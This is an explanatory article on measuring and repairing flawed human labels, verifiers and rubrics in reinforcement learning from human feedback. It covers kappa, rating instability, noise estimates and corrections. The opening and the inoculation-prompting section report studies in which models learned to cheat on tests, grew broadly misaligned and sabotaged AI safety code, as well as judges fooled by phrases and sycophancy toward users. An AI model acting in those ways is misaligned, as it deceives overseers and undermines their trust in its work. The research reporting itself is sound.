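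As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made it behave well in conversation, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. Much of this wider misalignment disappeared when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, which again suggests that what a behaviour means in context affects how training on it generalises.

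The coding tasks rewarded cheating through gaps in their tests, so this happened without anyone writing malicious answers. But the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary gaps lead to the same result.

A little bad data can be enough to start a model cheating if later rewards reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of six models trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen those solutions also learned to cheat, but their performance only stalled.

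## How to tell whether labels measure the intended quality

Developers usually check labels by having two contributors label the same answers and seeing whether they agree. This tests *reliability* (how often repeating the work produces the same label) but not *validity* (whether the label records the quality the developer wanted to measure).

Labellers can agree with one another without measuring the intended quality. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree and succeeded, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime action series, which few viewers would accept.

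### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who pass most answers will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of answers on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two contributors check whether 100 of the health assistant's answers are correct.

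| | Second contributor passes | Second contributor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First contributor passes | 60 | 3 |
| First contributor fails | 2 | 35 |

They agree on 95 of the 100 answers. The first passes 63% of the answers and the second 62%, so by chance they would both pass 39.1% (0.63 × 0.62) and both fail 14.1% (0.37 × 0.38). The agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is therefore 0.531, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.531)/(1 − 0.531), or about 0.89, which most researchers would consider very high.

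An expert then checks the 60 answers that both contributors passed and finds that 25 are wrong. Both contributors had taken a confident tone as a sign of correctness, an error that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults of preference data. Kappa could not show this because its formula doesn't include the correct answers. If the expert also fails all 35 answers that both contributors failed, then on the 95 answers they agreed about, the contributors have a kappa of 1 with each other but only 0.51 with the expert.

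Many projects use a third person only to settle disagreements. Here that person would see five answers and none of the 25 shared errors.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic filters that flag controversial questions before they reach a company's chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but mainly because each left most questions unflagged. Of the 1,075 questions flagged by at least one filter, both flagged only 64, so kappa was 0.09.

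Labels can be good even when kappa is modest. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) analysed ratings of the factual accuracy of summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.50. The paper attributes the low figure to the large share of top scores. Those scores may mean that most summaries were accurate, or that the raters couldn't distinguish more accurate summaries from less accurate ones.

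### Asking the same person again

Another test of reliability is to show the same person the same item twice. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; earlier version titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) takes this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question when asked months apart, because they had no settled opinion but answered anyway.

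Ghafouri and colleagues divide contributors' responses into four types.

| Type | What produces the rating | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but must give a rating | Large changes when the item is repeated | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes when the wording changes | Ask more carefully |
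| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstands the task, or reads a criterion differently from others | Illogical ratings, or steady differences between groups | Correct the task or screen contributors |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real value or taste | Stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |

The repeat test used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

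The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54, and a reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. Four cases were artefacts, including a reply that merely repeated the user's question and scored 47 and then 1. The last case was classed as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

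These shares describe only ratings that had already changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result follows largely from this criterion. Their estimate of how often ratings change also depends heavily on which pairs they count. Ratings changed in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM in the main analysis, and in about 55% in a later check with a much larger pool.

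*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). For their rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this dataset and judged three of them equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons within those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In each of the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of comparisons the person rated the less harmful request more than 15 points higher.

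In one pair of equivalent requests about a nuclear reactor, the first was for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second was for a plan to raise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain such gaps, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks.

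The averages show which of these changes would matter in training. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only moved from 48 to 49 because individual changes cancelled out, as random noise does. In the reactor pair, 24% changed by that much and the average fell from 80 to 65. Either the wording shifted ratings in one direction or people saw a real difference between the requests. The second explanation remains possible because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

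Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent contributors reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts about harm. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five people, with 50 as the dividing line for rating a request as harmful. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of requests. The more consistent half of contributors rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

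The appendix to their paper reports a smaller effect for removing only the less consistent half. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure seems to combine the two, since they add up to 28 reversals, or 18.7%.

A more serious weakness of the measure is that it compares ratings of *different* requests. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 and every finance request 10 counts as perfectly consistent. Someone who rates mild requests 10 and severe ones 90 in both themes counts as no better than random, even though this second person is the one judging severity. Li and colleagues chose requests to range from mild to severe, so some of the "inconsistent" people may have been making careful distinctions.

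Nobody has yet shown that removing these people's labels would improve a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as an open question. They establish that some recorded preferences are unstable, but not how many are or how much they affect a trained model.

### People who steadily apply a different meaning

Repeating or rewording a question can show whether a contributor answers consistently, but not whether they understand the question as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one contributor may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each keeps to one meaning, both will pass these checks even though their labels measure different things. The two contributors who mistook confidence for correctness would also pass.

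Scores can reveal that some raters are consistently stricter than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a statistical model that estimates the quality of each summary together with the strictness of each of 15 raters. After this adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, ahead of the system with the highest raw average. But the model measures each rater's strictness relative to the other raters, so if all 15 gave confident summaries too much credit, the adjusted scores for those summaries would also be too high.

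Interviews can uncover shared misunderstandings that scores can't reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking 10 to 20 contributors how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. A contributor might say, "I passed it because it sounded sure of itself", which would show that they had judged confidence instead of the intended quality. However, people don't always know what influenced them. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, contributors marked irrelevant answers as less factual despite instructions to judge the facts separately, and they might not have mentioned this in an interview.

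Developers can also use *differential item functioning*, a method from exam design, to find items that two groups of contributors judge differently even though their overall standards are similar. Suppose nurses and non-nurses each rate 60% of the health assistant's answers as helpful. If 80% of the non-nurses but 40% of the nurses give that rating to replies that offer sympathy but omit dose limits, the groups probably mean different things by "helpful". The comparison can't show which meaning the developer wants, and it can't detect a misunderstanding that both groups share.

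Checking labels against an outside standard can reveal an error that contributors share. For the paracetamol question, the check needs a qualified person with access to dosing guidance and enough time to use it. It should include a random sample of answers that contributors agreed on. If 5% of the answers they passed are wrong, an expert who checks 60 randomly chosen passed answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Golden questions can reveal a shared error only if their answer keys come from a source that doesn't make the same mistake.

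The word "expert" can be misleading. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared an "expert group" with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of answers. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie. The experts were well-educated staff with extra training in annotation, and the pairs covered subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. The agreement therefore shows that both groups read the task in much the same way, but it doesn't show that either group was right.

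A model's success at predicting labels is weak evidence that the labels measure the intended quality. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, for which even expert raters were very unreliable. Some models achieved "super-human" results by standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable labels revealed that the models relied on misleading patterns and that both models and people showed racial bias.

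These checks vary widely in cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They estimate that a full programme, with repeats after a week or two, interviews and group comparisons, would cost at least half the original budget.

### What published noise rates count

Researchers often have only the finished dataset and can't question the people who labelled it. Some estimate its error rate from the labels alone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates for five datasets.

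| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues got the last two figures from an automatic tool, Cleanlab, and report no human check of the items it flagged. They describe those items only as potentially noisy, so the figures don't establish that almost half of the labels are wrong.

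Cleanlab uses a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019). A model learns to predict the labels, and the method finds items where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. A prediction is confident if its probability is at least as high as the average probability the model gives that label on items recorded with it.

This method works well when a good model could predict nearly every correct label, as with photographs of cats and dogs. Its results are much harder to interpret when the model can't predict the labels. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are labelled "chosen" and half "rejected", and the model can't tell which is which. Its predictions and the cut-off for each label are then all around 50%, so about half the predictions fall on the wrong side and the method flags about half the dataset. The same would happen whether the labels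 were mistakes or sincere choices that the model couldn't predict. SHP's 47.8% is close to half.

The labels in SHP also didn't come from paid contributors. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that the dataset's creators paired replies to Reddit posts in which the later reply had received more support than the earlier one. They inferred that the community preferred the later reply because it had less time to be seen. A vote count can be a poor measure of helpfulness, but that validity problem doesn't mean that 48% of the records misstate which reply received more support.

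HH-RLHF contains the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found other signs of noise in it. When researchers flipped some of its labels, the reward model's predictions fell towards 50% faster than for some other datasets. But HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar answers, and labels for such pairs are hard to predict even if everyone judges carefully. Pan and colleagues' approach also scores answers one at a time, while contributors to HH-RLHF chose between two. A good answer that lost to a better one may therefore look mislabelled when a model scores it alone.

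Northcutt and Jiang's method assumes that errors are random noise, but Pan and colleagues themselves argue that errors in preference data depend on the item. A model that has learned contributors' preference for longer answers won't flag those choices as errors, and may instead flag the people who chose the shorter answer. A low error estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels are valid, and a high one may count ambiguity, honest disagreement and correct labels from a minority as errors.

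Agreement rates can't separate these causes either. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. You would get that rate if every comparison had a right answer and each labeller independently got 16% of them wrong. You would also get it if nobody made a mistake but labellers were evenly divided by taste on 55% of the comparisons and unanimous on the rest.

### When disagreement is information

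Finding out why contributors disagree requires reading the answers they disagreed about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Preferences clearly diverged in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The MultiPref figure happens to match the noise estimate for HH-RLHF, but that estimate counts disagreements between a model and the recorded labels, not between people.

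The researchers then classified samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. An unclear request played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. Errors in the answers, which some contributors may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are approximate, because when three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. The results still suggest that not every disagreement is a mistake.

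Li and colleagues belong to the *pluralist* school, which holds that some disagreement reflects differences in people's values and that developers should preserve it. Suppose 60% of users want the health assistant to give short answers and 40% want more explanation. If the developer keeps every label, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the short answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If the developer replaces the labels with the majority verdict, the short answer wins every time, and training keeps widening the gap, so the reward model's scores no longer reflect how divided users are.

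Keeping every label may not be enough for a reward model to capture disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. Models that learned to predict both the average opinion and its spread were better at distinguishing comparisons people disagreed on from those they agreed on.

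Removing raters can introduce a similar error. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the raters was also more permissive. Excluding them would make a model trained on the ratings stricter. That might be an improvement if they were answering carelessly, but if they were applying their own values, it would remove one side of a real disagreement from the data.

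The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse tended to see more harm, while men and people with more education tended to see less. But the personal traits they measured together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from differences between requests, which limited how much traits could explain. The remaining differences between people could reflect values that nobody measured or the kind of instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

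Showing contributors the same item twice can help to separate chance variation from steady differences between people. Suppose two contributors disagree on 30% of comparisons, and a contributor who sees the same comparison weeks later changes sides 20% of the time. If contributors differed only by chance, the two rates would be equal, so the extra 10 percentage points must come from steady differences between them. Those differences could still come from different readings of "helpful", so a developer would need interviews to establish that they reflect different values.

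Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is noise when a label records something anyone can observe, such as whether an answer mentions the eight-tablet limit. It is informative when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a reply is condescending. They also reject the view that every label on a subjective question is equally valid, because people still misread and lose concentration. Passing the 25 wrong answers because they sounded confident was an error rather than an expression of a minority's values, since the doses in those answers are unsafe whatever anyone believes.

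When a question is subjective, it matters whose opinions the developer collects. To choose between two filters for controversial questions, Kraus and Kroll surveyed 80 people who resembled the product's users about 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. Agreement among respondents was low, at 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa, but on average they thought most of the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Kraus and Kroll therefore chose the stricter filter. Because the survey covered only those 50 questions, it could not reveal controversial questions that both filters had missed.

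## What can be repaired, and what information repair needs

Suppose contributors choose the longer of two equally accurate health answers three times out of four. Perhaps users value the extra detail, or perhaps they don't care about length and contributors mistake it for quality. If both explanations predict the same choices on every pair, no method that uses only those choices can tell which is true.

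When two explanations give every possible set of labels the same probability, a method that uses only the labels can't reliably pick the right one, because it will behave the same way whichever is true. In the Bradley-Terry model, the labels put the longer answer ahead by about 1.1 points. That lead is the sum of what users value and what contributors add by mistake. A split of 1.1 and 0 fits the labels exactly as well as 0 and 1.1, or 0.6 and 0.5. More labels make the estimate of the total more precise but don't help to divide it between the two sources.

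Developers may know things that the labels don't record, such as that contributors had only 90 seconds for each comparison, or that users read the answers on their phones. Every repair depends on some knowledge or assumption of this kind, but the labels can't confirm it. From the same labels, a developer who assumes that contributors have no bias will conclude that users value length at 1.1 points, while one who assumes that users are indifferent to length will put that value at zero. Testing either assumption takes new data. For example, the developer could give a random half of the contributors twice as much time. If their preference for longer answers falls from 75% to 60%, time pressure caused part of it.

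### Statistical repair when errors are independent

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate people's error rates without an answer key, provided that several people judge the same items. Their method starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority verdict. It compares each contributor's labels with those guesses to estimate that person's error rate. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

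Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal mark health answers as safe or unsafe, and each errs equally often on both kinds. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of answers, Ana and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits: 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal. When Ana marks an answer unsafe and the other two mark it safe, a majority vote records "safe". But if safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the answer has a 49% chance of being unsafe given these accuracies, so the developer would do better to ask an expert.

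The assumption that people do better than chance is necessary because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, with every true label reversed. Independence is harder to guarantee. If Ben and Cal are each right 80% of the time but make identical mistakes because they use the same shortcut, they always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ana 74% of the time. The same calculation would then give Ben and Cal accuracies of 100% and Ana only 74%, even though Ana is the most accurate of the three.

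A developer who knows how often labels flip at random can also allow for this in training. In preference training, if contributors click the wrong answer with probability e, an answer that should win with probability m will be recorded as the winner with probability e + (1 − 2e)m. The training program applies this formula to the reward model's prediction, then compares the result with the recorded choice.

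In the earlier example, where 20% of clicks were wrong, one answer won only 73% of its comparisons. The corrected probability is (0.73 − 0.2)/0.6, or 88%, which restores the true lead of about two points.

The same correction makes systematic errors worse. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 75% of the time, the correction raises that probability to 92% and the longer answer's lead from 1.1 points to 2.4. The formula assumes that mistakes pull every preference towards 50%, so it pushes every preference away from 50%, including the mistaken ones.

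Developers can correct a verifier's rewards in a similar way. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the average reward is 0.2 for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones. Subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing by the gap between these averages (J, here 0.7) restores them to 0 and 1. Gupta and Joshi call this a *backward correction* and note that it becomes unreliable as J approaches zero. A *forward correction* needs only the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. With real verifiers, these methods added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward in one study, and up to 6.7 points in another that estimated the error rates from a set of checked answers.

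### Why corrections don't repair wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. When half the answer keys in their mathematics data were wrong, the correction and four other modified training algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys. None beat ordinary training on the faulty keys by more than two points on every benchmark. On the database questions with accidental human errors, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the repaired items.

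An average error rate doesn't identify which answer keys are wrong. A correction based on it treats every question alike, so a key that matches a common mistake still rewards that mistake.

Gupta and Joshi's later survey, which covers studies up to September 2026, reports no remedy for wrong answer keys except rechecking them. It does show that correction can help with some non-random errors. When a checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. But the method sent about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier, so it had information the original checker lacked.

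Pan and colleagues designed a method for preference data in which the error rate varies between items. It compares each label with the reward model's scores for answers of similar meaning, then removes the share of the data that fits those scores worst. They report that it produced better reward models than rival methods did. However, like Cleanlab, it may reject the choices of the few contributors who don't share the majority's preference for longer answers.

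### Repairs that add information

To find out whether users value length, the developer could ask 100 of them to compare one pair of answers each, with no time limit. If about half choose the longer answer, the contributors' 75% mostly reflects error. Even a sample this small could distinguish error from a real preference for length. Users can't judge whether a dose is right, so an expert has to check that.

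Having an expert check a random sample of items gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but checking a targeted sample can repair more for the same money. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models trained with their own most common answers as answer keys. Buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers targeted the purchases, but not when they chose problems at random. In another study, repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests removed about half of the undeserved credit.

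In some subjects, real outcomes can replace opinions. One group of researchers had models use their most common answer as the answer key only if a proof checker confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct keys. Outcomes are much less useful to the health assistant's developer, since most headaches go away whatever the assistant recommends. Signals such as thumbs-up ratings arrive sooner, but they are opinions and can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

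A stronger verifier also adds information, but often improves the policy less than its accuracy suggests. One verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A small language model that reviewed only the answers a rule-based checker had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In another study, retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that its errors had caused in earlier runs, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

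Occasional access to even a perfect verifier may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and the policy still produced the phrase that triggered the error.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A perfect verifier would still apply an incomplete rubric. Three methods from 2026 try to make rubrics harder to exploit.

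*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tested hiding a random part of each rubric, an idea Mahmoud and colleagues had left untested. At each training step, the program ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria. It scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because it meets a single four-point criterion, and another leads by four because it meets four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers still lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, while the second's usually stays between one and three. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the method, not as an established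 explanation of its results.

They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger outside judge. Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised the outside judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Hiding 60% lowered the medical score slightly.

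Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline. The best medical score at any point in training was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained little from dropout. But finding that moment requires an outside judge, because the training judge's scores kept rising.

If a rubric repeats a requirement, hiding one copy leaves the others in place. With three near-copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* hides similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. Neither form of dropout can add a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and both of their judges were language models.

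### Attacking and rewriting the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that looks for missing criteria in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that says "Paris" and places it in Asia. A second judge confirms that the fault matters, and another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. It repeats the process for up to seven rounds.

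The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a faulty answer, so including a concrete bad answer seems to matter. When used to train three small models, the rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

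For the headache question, an attacker might well produce the padded answer that gives false advice about stomach ulcers. The system would add a criterion about length only if its judge treated length as a fault. Language models fill all the roles, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can enter the revised rubric.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), also from October, revises criteria during training, using the policy's own answers. Fan and Yoon first showed how often judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

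Their judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the required content and has evidence to support it. Only the lowest score counts. The reward also falls if the judge finds the answer irrelevant, incoherent or padded. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

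On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with expert labels, three models scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher when trained with MetaRubric than with ordinary rubric training. But other training algorithms with a fixed judge achieved most of that gain, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. On the harder HealthBench questions, with a language model as the judge, MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary training. The researchers ran each setting only once.

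When Fan and Yoon retrained a model from the start on the finished HealthBench rubrics, it scored 9.04, only slightly above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 from ordinary training. The full method scored 13.02. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing the reward as the model's mistakes change, so a developer can't assume that a rubric repaired for one model will help the next.

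### Describing the flaw in the training prompt

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the faulty labels or rewards but changes the training prompt to ask for the flawed behaviour. The developer removes that request before deployment, hoping that the flaw will disappear too.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. The model already gives a Spanish answer a high probability after that prompt, so training has less to change in its general behaviour.

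Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a labelling error, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, at least with the best wording.

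A one-word change to a training instruction can greatly alter its effect. In a test of whether a model would agree with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found that two of the six models they tested became more likely to produce the flawed behaviour when prompted to.

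Results from reinforcement learning are mostly encouraging. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned on other tests. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier results, although Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

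They also tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had received no protection. A model's stated view of a flaw therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will learn from being rewarded for exploiting that flaw.

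The flaw can also return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the same prompt later appeared with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In some of their other experiments, harmless instructions with similar wording also triggered misaligned answers, as did instructions with the opposite meaning.

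Inoculation can also make the desired behaviour harder to learn. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a small set of clean examples, shown under different prompts, preserved more of the desired behaviour and further reduced the flaw.

The health assistant's developer could add "This user wants as much detail as possible" to the training prompts and remove it after training. But the developer would first need to know that contributors prefer more detail than users want, which the labels alone can't show.

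### Matching the repair to the cause

Errors from wording or incentives usually call for new labels, because contributors answered a different question or didn't do the work. Relabelling a sample can show how much of the old data is still usable. Suppose contributors marked replies that omitted a possible side effect, and the developer now wants to know which replies are unsafe to send. If experts judge 200 of the marked replies and find nearly all safe, the old marks are no use as safety labels. For incentive errors, records of pay, working time and platform help the developer decide which batches to check first.

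| Cause | Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | More labels for each item, Dawid and Skene's weighting, or a corrected loss | Independent errors, and either several contributors per item or known error rates |
| Task wording | A reworded question and new labels | A clear decision about the target, and a sample labelled under both wordings if the developer wants to keep old data |
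| Rubric omission | A new criterion, found by experts or by attacking the rubric, followed by retraining | A person or model that recognises the missing quality |
| Incentives | Different pay or selection rules, then new labels for the affected work | Records of how people worked, and checks by someone who doesn't share their shortcut |
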